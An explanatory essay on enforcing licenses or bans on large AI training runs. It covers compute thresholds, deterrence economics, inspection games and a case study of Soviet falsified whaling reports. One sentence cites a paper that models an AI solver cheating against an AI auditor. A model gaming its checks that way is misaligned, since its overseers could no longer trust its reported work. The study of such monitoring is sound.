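# Licensing or banning large AI training runs when hidden runs are hard to detect

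## What a license or a ban on AI training would control

Companies train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. They then run the finished model for customers, and each copy needs only a few chips. Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and campaigners have proposed that governments control training. Some want to require a license for every training run above a certain size, and others want to ban such runs. Either rule depends on governments' ability to detect runs that their owners want to hide.

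### Training runs and FLOP

A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through the model and adjust the parameters a little each time, until the model performs well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, because nearly all of these operations are currently done on numbers with fractional parts.

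FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Nvidia A100, a data-center chip that Heim and Koessler use as an example, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^26. A legislator can therefore set a compute threshold on a run's total operations or on a cluster's speed, but a cluster below the speed threshold can still complete a large run if it operates for long enough.

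There is some dispute over which operations to count. Pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, uses a huge amount of general data. Fine-tuning and practice on particular tasks come after it. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, but that advice is now dated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put its effort into the later stages on a smaller model.

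The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though this estimate is more than a year old. Epoch AI also finds that the computation in frontier runs has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold). Larger runs may exist, because developers often treat the exact figure as proprietary (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*). When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation from a model's test scores, a method it describes in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

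Later sections often refer to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips now commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that such a cluster draws about 10 megawatts, or about as much as 8,000 American homes. That is small by the industry's standards. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, run by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the capacity of some 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. World capacity exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026), so 10,000 chips are less than a thousandth of the total. At full rated speed, they would need more than a year and a half to do as much computation as the Grok 4 training run. In practice they would need much longer, because chips run well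 below their rated speed during training.

### Why regulators look at computation

Governments worry about dangerous models, but nobody can measure a model's danger before it exists. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) stress that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a regulator has to choose which models deserve attention before anyone knows what they can do. As a first approach, they suggest choosing models trained with a very large amount of computation. Companies plan big runs carefully and can estimate the total in advance, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or design. A developer who cuts computation to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model if the methods stay the same, which Heim and Koessler consider a strong argument for the measure. Test scores are easier to adjust without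 giving up much ability.

Computation also requires hardware that few companies make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines. Anyone tracking the chips can therefore start at a handful of factories. Cost also limits the number of developers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), on the blog Second Thoughts, developing a leading model now costs billions in total, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. A rule with a high threshold would therefore not apply to universities and small firms.

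The case for acting at the training stage rests on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to frontier development. The parameters of the best openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government may be unable to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

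### From notification to ban

The mildest way for a government to restrict an activity is to require notification, where the operator must tell the authority but may then go ahead. In Britain, for example, someone who opens a café registers with the local council, which cannot refuse. The United States required notification for the largest training runs under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also requires it, and adds safety duties.

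Under a licensing system, nobody may carry out an activity, such as driving a car, until an authority gives permission. The permission usually comes with conditions and inspection, and the authority can revoke it. Anderljung and colleagues treat registration and reporting as one building block of oversight, and discuss licenses to deploy a model, and potentially to develop one, as a way to enforce standards.

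A quota limits how much of a permitted activity each holder, or all holders together, may carry out. For example, an angler may be allowed to take home five trout a day. An AI quota could be a yearly allowance of FLOP.

A temporary pause stops everyone for a fixed time or until some condition is met. For example, a water company forbids garden hoses during a drought and lifts the order when the reservoirs fill. A permanent ban, such as the one on selling leaded petrol for cars, has no planned end.

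These steps overlap. A quota of zero is a ban, and so is a license on terms that nobody can meet. Legislators can also combine them. Koopmanschap and Barten sort recent treaty proposals by two kinds of threshold: a "regulated" one, above which a run needs a license or monitoring, and a "strict" one, above which nobody may train.

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the milder the requirements based on it should be. They would use the amount of training computation to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, and base most decisions about safeguards on the test results. Barnett's plan instead prohibits training above a set number of FLOP, because copies of a finished model can spread before anyone tests it. Which of them is right depends mostly on how bad the worst model could be. Computation is too crude a measure to justify a ban if a mistake means a flawed product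 that its maker can withdraw, but waiting for better evidence looks like the greater risk if a mistake means a catastrophe from a file that nobody can recall.

### Three ways to break the rule

A license holder may violate the license by letting a run continue past the permitted amount of computation, or by describing training as ordinary service to customers. The authority knows the building, the owner and roughly how many chips are inside, but not what the chips are computing. To find out, it can send inspectors, measure power use and network traffic, or repeat part of the declared work. If doubts remain, it can order the power shut off.

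An outsider can train in an undeclared facility. The authority must find the facility before it can investigate what happens there, using clues such as purchases, electricity use, cooling equipment and staff who talk. These clues get weaker as the facility gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared facilities to be the first task to fail as thresholds fall. They treat it as separate from the related task of tracking new chips from the factory to keep more of them from reaching hidden sites.

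Someone can also divide a run so that no part reaches the threshold. Some bank customers do the same when they split a large cash deposit to stay under the reporting threshold. The parts may sit in several data centers, under several companies' names, or in successive stages of one project, and each may be lawful on its own and look harmless to an inspector. The violator hides only the connection between them, so to prove the offence an authority has to combine records from different firms, perhaps in different countries. Koopmanschap and Barten do not treat this as a separate category. They ask for monitoring of every combination of chips above the threshold, which still requires the authority to find out which parts belong together.

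The first of these offences can still occur under a ban, even though a ban leaves no license holders. Under the regime that Barnett describes, nobody may train above the threshold, but companies still serve existing models from monitored data centers. The chips there can also train models, so a company allowed to run a data center could use it for banned training.

### Why thresholds have to fall

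The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough indicator of its danger, even when a legal threshold is first set. According to Heim and Koessler, more computation goes with smaller prediction errors, smaller errors with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and they call computation "a very crude proxy" for risk. GPT-5, for example, came from a smaller training run than an earlier model did.

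In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that the score covers only pre-training and changes with how the text is split up. On OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. Perplexity is also less useful for detecting hidden runs because measuring it requires access to the model, whereas chips and electricity leave traces outside the building.

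A threshold also goes out of date, because better methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives an example in which the requirement falls to a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 takes only about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware also improves, providing about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year. This does not change the number of FLOP in a training run, but it lets more people afford one.

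How fast the requirement falls is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and says the guess might change from one day to the next. The published estimates he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated about sixfold. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) finds 1.6-fold, but holds the data and model size fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest run that reaches a given test score, and combines the trends using weights that its author calls subjective. The last column of the table is calculated from each rate.

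| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a tenth of the computation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | about 5 years |
| Scher and Thiergart's example | 3-fold | about 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | about 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | about 7 months |

The estimates vary for several reasons. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and tests go out of date quickly, so some trend lines are based on only a few models. Most estimates miss the gains from later training stages. The estimates also measure different things. The rate at which followers catch up is probably the most relevant measure for someone who wants to secretly reproduce what a leading company has already done. That rate is likely to be high, since a follower can learn from the leader's outputs.

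*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that holds generally, a violator with a small cluster gains less than the averages suggest, and a ban that stopped companies from doing larger runs would slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. However, the paper's experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates from there across five orders of magnitude.

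The rate of efficiency gains could also rise, because AI systems already do part of the research that produces them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models what happens as AI does more of this research while the stock of chips and human researchers stays fixed. He finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty in his model is, again, the present rate of efficiency gains.

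Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise thresholds. Experience may show that models of a given size are harmless, and cheaper computation brings ever more small developers under the rule. Those are good reasons to raise the threshold of a notification rule, where an unnecessary report is a small burden. But if a rule is meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, the authority has to lower the threshold as the computation needed for that ability falls, and each reduction covers smaller and more numerous clusters. Barnett considers the extreme case, in which someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Control through computation would probably then be infeasible. He concludes that governments that want to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some of the research too.

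## How the chance of detection decides between a license and a ban

No authority will find every hidden training run, especially if it has to keep lowering the threshold. A rule can still work, because a company has to decide whether to break it before knowing if anyone will notice, and a moderate risk of a large penalty may deter it. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how large that risk has to be, mostly for ordinary crime, pollution and drugs. Their models also help explain why an authority might be able to enforce a ban but not a license, or the reverse.

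### The deterrence condition

The usual starting point is Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. Suppose a violation brings a gain G, the penalty is F, and the authority finds and proves the violation with probability p. A risk-neutral violator, who cares only about the average outcome, expects to net G − pF. The penalty deters this violator when pF is greater than G, so p must be greater than G/F.

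Here is an example with invented figures. A hidden training run is worth $1 billion to a company and the penalty is $4 billion, so the break-even probability of detection is 25%. Under a ban, the authority detects 30% of violations. When the government replaces the ban with licenses, hidden runs become harder to pick out among the lawful ones, and detection falls to 15%. Adding inspections to the licenses raises detection to 28%.

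| Rule | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Average result of a hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 30% | $1.2 billion | loss of $200 million |
| License without inspections | 15% | $0.6 billion | gain of $400 million |
| License with inspections | 28% | $1.12 billion | loss of $120 million |

The ban and the inspected license both deter the company. The license also allows lawful training, so a government that considers licensed runs safe should prefer it, even though the chance of detecting a hidden run is slightly lower than under the ban. If inspections could raise that chance to no more than 20%, only the ban would deter the company.

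The break-even probability of detection depends on whether a violator keeps the gain when caught. The company in the example keeps its $1 billion, as it might if copies of the model have already spread. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking the work of contractors who fine-tune models, gives the condition for deterring a violator who loses the gain when caught: the penalty divided by the gain must exceed (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of detection. With a penalty four times the gain, the break-even probability falls from 25% to 20%. An authority that can seize a model before anyone copies it can therefore deter violations with a lower chance of detection.

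The chance of detection needed to deter a company also depends on what it could do lawfully. Under a ban, its only alternative to a hidden run is not to train, whereas under a license a company that qualifies can train openly and would gain from cheating only what it saves on the license conditions. If the company in the example could earn $600 million from a licensed run, hiding would bring it an extra $400 million, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for India's data-protection law, also with illustrative figures. Compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, while a violation risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage worth another billion. The firm complies if the chance of punishment is above 2.9%. The book concludes that, with fines that large, compliance depends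 on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

For a company that cannot get a license, a licensing system works like a ban, because the company has no lawful way to do a large training run. The difference is that licensing allows more lawful activity, which the company can use to conceal an illegal run.

Even when a rule meets the deterrence condition, someone may break it and succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back AI development and check on each other. If the country that is behind cheats at the start of the agreement, the other has 12 months to catch it. Verification that produces a finding every 31 months on average has a 32% chance of catching the cheating in time, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. A country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing that to 10% would take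 about six times as many findings a month. But a country will not join if the burden of verification outweighs what it gains from the agreement. A government that fears a catastrophe from a single run therefore needs much more detection than the deterrence condition requires, and may find that others will not accept it.

### How lawful activity masks unlawful activity

The example took the fall in detection from 30% to 15% as given. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an alarm is true, can explain a fall of that kind. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 lawful clusters and 5 unlawful ones, and that the authority screens them all by their electricity use. The screening flags 90% of the unlawful clusters and, by mistake, 5% of the lawful ones. The probability that a flagged cluster is unlawful is then:

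(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 4.5 / 54.5 ≈ 8%

Lawful clusters outnumber unlawful ones by 200 to 1, so about eleven out of twelve alarms are false even though the screening is fairly accurate. These false alarms weaken deterrence when inspectors are scarce. If the authority has staff for ten visits, it can follow up fewer than a fifth of its alarms and has about a 17% chance of finding any given unlawful cluster. If no lawful clusters existed, every cluster it found would be a violation, ten visits would cover all the alarms, and the chance of finding any given unlawful cluster would be 90%.

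Under a ban on training, developers could still hide runs in data centers that serve existing models. To remove that cover completely, a government would have to ban all large clusters.

Licensing can also reduce masking. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 lawful clusters are on a register, and the authority is satisfied that they comply. It then needs to screen only unregistered clusters, where it can expect 2.5 false alarms and 4.5 true ones, so 64% of its alarms are true. However, this screening would miss a license holder who cheats inside a declared building, because it covers only unregistered clusters.

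Economists have used legal ivory sales to study how much masking matters in practice, but they disagree about the results.

### Taxes and rules that are cheap to check

Many economists would tax a harmful activity rather than license or ban it. A firm then continues only if the activity is worth more to the firm than the harm it causes, so the state does not need to know what stopping would cost each firm. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that a limit on quantity may still do better than a tax. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that his argument holds only if the tax rate is fixed, and that a tax is better if the state can make the rate rise with the harm or correct it when it turns out to be wrong. They also reject the view that uncertainty about the harm favors quantity limits, because the state can set the tax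 equal to the expected harm.

An AI tax might charge a rate per FLOP that rises steeply for the largest runs. The state would need to base that rate on an estimate of the expected harm from models that do not exist yet. It could collect the tax only if it knew how much computation each company had done, and a company that hid a run would not pay tax on it.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that this second problem can reverse the ranking. In their model, an enforcer gains from each conviction but has to pay to prove the case. The enforcer might be an official hoping for promotion or a neighbor who wants the nuisance to stop. It costs the enforcer nothing to discover breaches of a quantity rule, but it does cost something to discover unpaid taxes, because firms can disguise what they have produced.

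Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conviction is worth 10 to the enforcer, proof costs 4, and discovering an unpaid tax costs 8. The enforcer gains 6 by pursuing someone who breaks a ban, but would lose 2 by pursuing a tax evader, because it must pay for both discovery and proof. So nobody enforces the tax, every firm carries on, and the ban is the better rule even though it also stops firms whose activity is worth more than the harm. If discovery cost only 5, the enforcer would gain 1 by pursuing evaders, so the tax would work and would be the better rule because it lets the valuable firms continue. If proof alone cost more than 10, neither rule would work.

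Glaeser and Shleifer's main example is a ban on Sunday liquor sales. A shop could avoid a special Sunday tax by recording its sales as Saturday's, but anyone walking past can see whether it is open on a Sunday. Glaeser and Shleifer also point out that neighbors and competitors can rarely tell whether a firm has produced more than its license allows, so a license can have the same weakness as a tax. The state could pay enforcers more for each conviction, but that would encourage them to bring false cases. People also look for ways around crude rules. When Mexico barred its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks did so anyway through swap contracts with foreign partners.

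The result depends on breaches of the ban being easy to see, but a training run is not visible from the street. Even inside a data center, an inspector enforcing a ban on training above a threshold would have to work out what the chips were computing. A ban on unlicensed clusters above a certain size is closer to the liquor example, because an inspector could find a breach by counting the chips.

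### What happens when people still want the banned thing

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, agree that a banned good is useful evidence once found, but object that finding it can be very expensive for the police. In their example of illegal drugs, a dealer's expected cost per unit sold is (c + h + pF)/(1 − p), where c is the ordinary cost of supply, h is the amount spent on hiding, p is the chance of capture and F is the penalty. Dividing by 1 − p accounts for the goods the police confiscate. For example, if c is $10, h is $5, p is 20% and F is $50, the cost is about $31. Competition brings the price to that level, and the higher price reduces consumption.

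How much a higher price reduces consumption depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1%. Estimates for illegal drugs vary a lot but center on about −0.5. At that value, a 10% increase in price cuts consumption by about 5%, so buyers spend more in total, and stricter enforcement draws more resources into the illegal trade. The state also spends more, because the cost of policing each unit rises while the number of units falls only slowly. Becker and colleagues calculate that, at this elasticity, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if drug use harms others by more than twice what it is worth to the users.

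They show that a taxed legal market may reduce consumption more than a ban would. The state pursues tax evaders as hard as it would pursue dealers under a ban, so selling illegally remains just as expensive. It then sets the tax so that the legal price is slightly below the illegal one. In the model, nobody has a reason to sell illegally, and the state avoids most of the cost of catching and punishing people. This assumes that demand does not rise much when the good becomes legal, and they admit the evidence on that is unclear.

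Demand for the strongest AI models may also be inelastic, since a company that falls behind could lose most of its customers, but that is a guess. The comparison with drugs is weaker in another way, because drug policy tries to reduce the total harm from many sales that each add a little, whereas a ban on training is meant to prevent a small number of runs, any one of which might be disastrous. By Becker and colleagues' calculation, a ban is better when the harm is large enough compared with the private value, though their point about the cost of enforcement still applies.

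A legal market may not drive out the illegal one, because illegal suppliers can cut their prices. Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), in *Weeding out the dealers?*, report that Québec's state shop first sold cannabis at 8 to 10 Canadian dollars a gram, close to the dealers' price. By March 2019 the average illegal price had fallen below 6 dollars. The share of people over 15 who used cannabis rose from 14% in 2018 to nearly 20% in 2021. Auriol and colleagues calculate an "eviction price", a legal price low enough that dealers could not keep any customers without losing money. In their estimates for the United States, this price changes with policy.

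| Policy | Eviction price per ounce | Increase in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: buyers face a 0.1% chance of arrest and a $1,000 fine | $98 | 53–91% |
| No enforcement against illegal suppliers | $42 | 64–111% |
| Consumers value legal cannabis twice as highly relative to illegal cannabis | $186 | 37–63% |

Sanctions on dealers let the state charge more for the legal product without losing customers to the dealers, which limits the growth in consumption. Consumption still rises in every case. Auriol and colleagues find that a ban works best if the government's only aim is to minimize total use for a given enforcement budget.

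An AI licensing authority would have to make a similar choice. If licenses are cheap and the conditions light, few companies have a reason to train in secret, but more companies will train. Strict conditions reduce the number of licensed runs but give more companies a reason to hide. If the authority searches for unlicensed runs and punishes the companies behind them, it can demand more from license holders before hiding becomes attractive. But if it wants no runs above some size, letting licensed competitors drive hidden developers out of business does not help, because it wants to prevent the licensed runs too.

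### Why penalties cannot rise without limit

Detection costs money, while a fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker saw that a state facing risk-neutral offenders could therefore catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. In the example of the hidden training run, a 15% chance of detection would be enough to deter the developer with a penalty above $6.7 billion, and a 1% chance would be enough with a penalty above $100 billion. States rarely do this. Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012), in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms*, say that the puzzle of why they don't is sometimes called the "Becker conundrum", and that many of the 200 or more articles on the economics of enforcement since 1968 try to solve it.

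Bankruptcy limits how much a fine can deter. If the company in the example has only $3 billion to lose, a $4 billion fine deters it no more than a $3 billion fine would. The break-even probability of detection rises to 33%, so even the ban, with its 30% chance of detection, no longer deters the company. Prison can add to the penalty, but it costs the state more than a fine does.

Fines that bankrupt violators also affect lawful firms. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the state takes its fine before a bankrupt firm repays its investors. Investors cannot tell which firms are cheating, so they charge every firm in the industry a higher interest rate. Cheating firms also borrow too much, because they expect not to repay all of it if they are caught. Davidson and colleagues conclude that moderate fines with frequent inspections are best when inspections are cheap, and that bankrupting fines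 can be worthwhile when inspections are expensive. Inspections to find hidden data centers would probably be expensive.

Severe penalties can also make convictions harder to get because, as Becker mentions, judges and juries may refuse to convict. An alarm with an 8% chance of being true might justify an inspection, but no reasonable court would ruin a company because of it. If the government doubles the penalty in the example to $8 billion, and courts become so cautious that the chance of conviction falls from 15% to 7%, the expected penalty falls from $600 million to $560 million.

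Courts also have to keep punishment in proportion to the offence. For this reason, Auriol and colleagues treat the fine for buying cannabis as fixed. They add that larger fines would clog the courts because many offenders could not pay. Davidson and colleagues mention a practical reason for proportion in their survey of earlier work. If a small breach carries the same penalty as a large one, a violator has no reason to stop at the small one. A company that had slightly exceeded its licensed computation might as well continue to ten times the limit.

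Raising the chance of conviction and raising the penalty by the same percentage deter equally only if the violator is risk-neutral. Becker shows that someone who likes taking risks responds more to the higher chance of conviction. American data on seven serious crimes usually showed this pattern. A developer that believes it must win a race no matter what may behave the same way, and spending on detection would then deter it more than a larger fine.

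### Random inspections

In the models so far, the authority chooses a detection probability and the company responds. In practice, the authority also responds to the company, and may stop inspecting if it expects to find nothing. Game theorists call this an inspection game. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced these games in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including auditing and environmental control.

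In the simplest version, an authority decides whether to inspect a license holder, and the holder decides whether to cheat. If the authority expects the holder to comply, it would rather save the cost of a visit. But a holder that expects no visit would rather cheat, which would make the authority want to inspect. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides randomize.

The authority inspects just often enough to make the license holder indifferent between cheating and complying. If the holder gains $1 billion by cheating, the penalty is $4 billion and inspections always find violations, the authority inspects 25% of the time. If inspections find only half of all violations, it inspects 50% of the time. The holder cheats just often enough to make the authority indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If an inspection costs $10 million and catching a violation is worth $2 billion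 to the authority, the holder cheats 0.5% of the time.

If the government doubles the penalty to $8 billion, the authority needs to inspect only 12.5% of the time, and the holder still cheats 0.5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and applies the game to one AI model that solves problems and another that audits it. How often the holder cheats depends only on the authority's costs and benefits, so if visits become twice as expensive, the holder cheats twice as often.

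The authority can escape the paradox by committing in advance to a random inspection schedule. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) shows that the other party then complies for as long as inspections remain, even though the inspection probabilities are the same as without the commitment. A law could provide this commitment by requiring a minimum rate of random visits. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that announcing the inspection procedure can also secure compliance when inspections sometimes raise false alarms.

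Von Stengel's game also covers an inspector who has only a few visits to make and a violator who can count them. His formula for the version without commitment gives the violator's average profit. For example, a violator might plan one violation in a year divided into months. If caught, he would lose the gain and face a penalty of four times the gain. If the inspector has one visit, the violator can still expect a profit of 69% of the gain, because he can often wait until the visit is over. The profit falls to 22% with three visits and to less than 1% with six. A license holder that knows how many visits the authority can make could wait in the same way.

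Spot checks are similarly weak against small violations. In *ReplayAudit*'s example, an auditor re-runs 10 of 200 recorded pieces of a job. If ten pieces are false, a penalty of about one and a half times the gain is enough to deter cheating. If only one is false, the auditor finds it 5% of the time, so the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain.

### When quotas and permits become unenforceable

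These models suggest six conditions under which violators are likely to profit from breaking a quota or permit. Three of them also weaken a ban: violators can divide the activity, penalties are too low, and outsiders can enter cheaply. The other three weaken enforcement most where part of the activity is lawful.

1. The authority knows how much a holder has used only from the holder's own reports. A holder that exceeds its quota can then simply report a lower figure. Without an independent measurement, such as a meter reading, more inspectors would only be checking the same false figures.

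2. Lawful and unlawful output look alike. Most alarms are then false, as in the example of the 1,000 clusters, and inspectors use up their time on lawful holders. Even when they find unlawful output, its owner can claim that it came from a permitted source.

3. Violators can divide the activity. Each part may then be below the threshold, as in a split training run, or too small for a spot check to find.

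4. The largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain. If the violator also keeps the gain, breaking the rule pays even when detection is certain. The limit may come from the law or from how much the violator owns.

5. Outsiders can enter cheaply. A license holder has a business to lose, but a newcomer may have almost nothing. When the United States prohibited alcohol, Becker and colleagues note, most of the legal producers left, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police took their place. Where entry is cheap, another violator can soon replace each one that the authority shuts down.

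6. The inspector depends on the inspected. A holder's compliance depends on what a finding is worth to the inspector, and it is worth less if the holder pays the inspector's salary, supplies the data or may offer the next job. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an enforcer who gains less from a conviction than it costs to prove will not bring the case, even after seeing the violation.

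## Whaling quotas and the Soviet fleet's false catch reports

Twentieth-century whaling quotas met at least four of the six conditions for unenforceable permits. The regulator relied entirely on each country's own catch reports, and the Soviet Union filed false ones from 1948 into the 1970s. In all, it killed more than 530,000 whales and reported about 355,000. Soviet biologists secretly kept many of the true records, so researchers can now compare what the regulator knew with what the fleets did, which is rarely possible with hidden violations.

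### How the quotas worked

Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose member governments meet to set catch limits. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, the IWC set one yearly Antarctic limit for all countries together, counted in "blue whale units". A unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each of these gave about the same amount of oil. Whalers could fill the limit with any of these species, so it did little to protect one that was becoming scarce. Separate rules protected right whales, and later humpbacks and blue whales, and forbade the killing of calves, nursing mothers and undersized animals.

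The convention did not let the IWC divide the limit among countries, so the fleets raced each other for it. In 1962 the five countries whaling in the Antarctic agreed on shares among themselves, and the Soviet Union got 20%. Each country reported the number, species, sex, length and position of its whales to a statistics bureau. Every factory ship, which processed the whales its catcher boats brought in, had to carry an inspector, but the inspector came from the ship's own country. The IWC could not punish anyone and had no procedure for members to report each other's violations. A government could also exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days.

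Even honest whalers would have killed too many whales under these limits. In 1958 the limit was about 15,000 units, although the IWC's scientists suggested 10,000. Whaling governments, above all the Netherlands, argued that estimates of the whale population were too uncertain to justify a cut. The IWC made large cuts only after three independent scientists carried out its first formal assessments, and by the 1965–66 season the limit had fallen to 4,500.

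### Two sets of records

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs the fraud from interviews with former whalers and biologists and from secret Soviet reports. The state set each fleet a production target without adjusting it to fit the International Whaling Commission's limits. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting the target and 60% for beating it by 20%. A fleet's output one year often became its target for the next, so crews had to kill more whales each year to keep earning the bonus.

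On board, the crew and scientists recorded each whale accurately on a form called a whale passport. The inspector and an officer known as the Engineer of Whaling then prepared a false version for the IWC. They deleted protected whales or relabeled them as fin, sei or minke whales, which were usually legal to catch, and added half a meter or a meter to the recorded length of whales slightly below the minimum. The fisheries ministry in Moscow probably combined the fleets' figures and kept the total within the Soviet quota.

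In the 1966–67 season, for example, the factory ship *Sovetskaya Ukraina* and its catchers reported 2,727 whales, all of legal species. According to *A Whale of a Deception*, by Clapham and Ivashchenko, they had killed 5,127. The table gives Ivashchenko and Clapham's compilation of the Soviet totals for the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986.

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
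| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The Soviet Union reported about one humpback for every 18 that it killed. It also reported about 8,000 more fin whales than it killed, probably to pass off oil and meat from protected species as lawful. These false entries could mask the illegal catch only because fin whaling was legal.

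The inspectors had little reason to interfere. The ministry that ran the whaling paid their salaries, and they received the same production bonuses as the crews. A 1967 inspectors' report lists both reducing violations and helping to meet the state's targets as part of their main task. In 1968 the inspector of one North Pacific fleet recorded 869 illegal catches, for which the ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people. The fines totalled 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles a person, roughly a week's basic pay. That year another fleet received two telegrams from Moscow at the same time, one objecting to illegal catches and the other suggesting that the fleet exceed its target by 12,000 tons.

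The false reports also led the IWC to make worse rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to encourage them to switch to females, which were already badly depleted.

### Suspicion without proof

Other countries had plenty of clues that the Soviet catch reports were false. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand. Humpback numbers collapsed, and whaling stations in both countries had to close. The Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that the reported catches could not account for so many deaths. Soviet fleets also returned two metal tags that they said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but according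 to IWC records, researchers had fired both into humpbacks. The Soviet Union had also increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four, while promising to keep to a quota that two could easily have filled.

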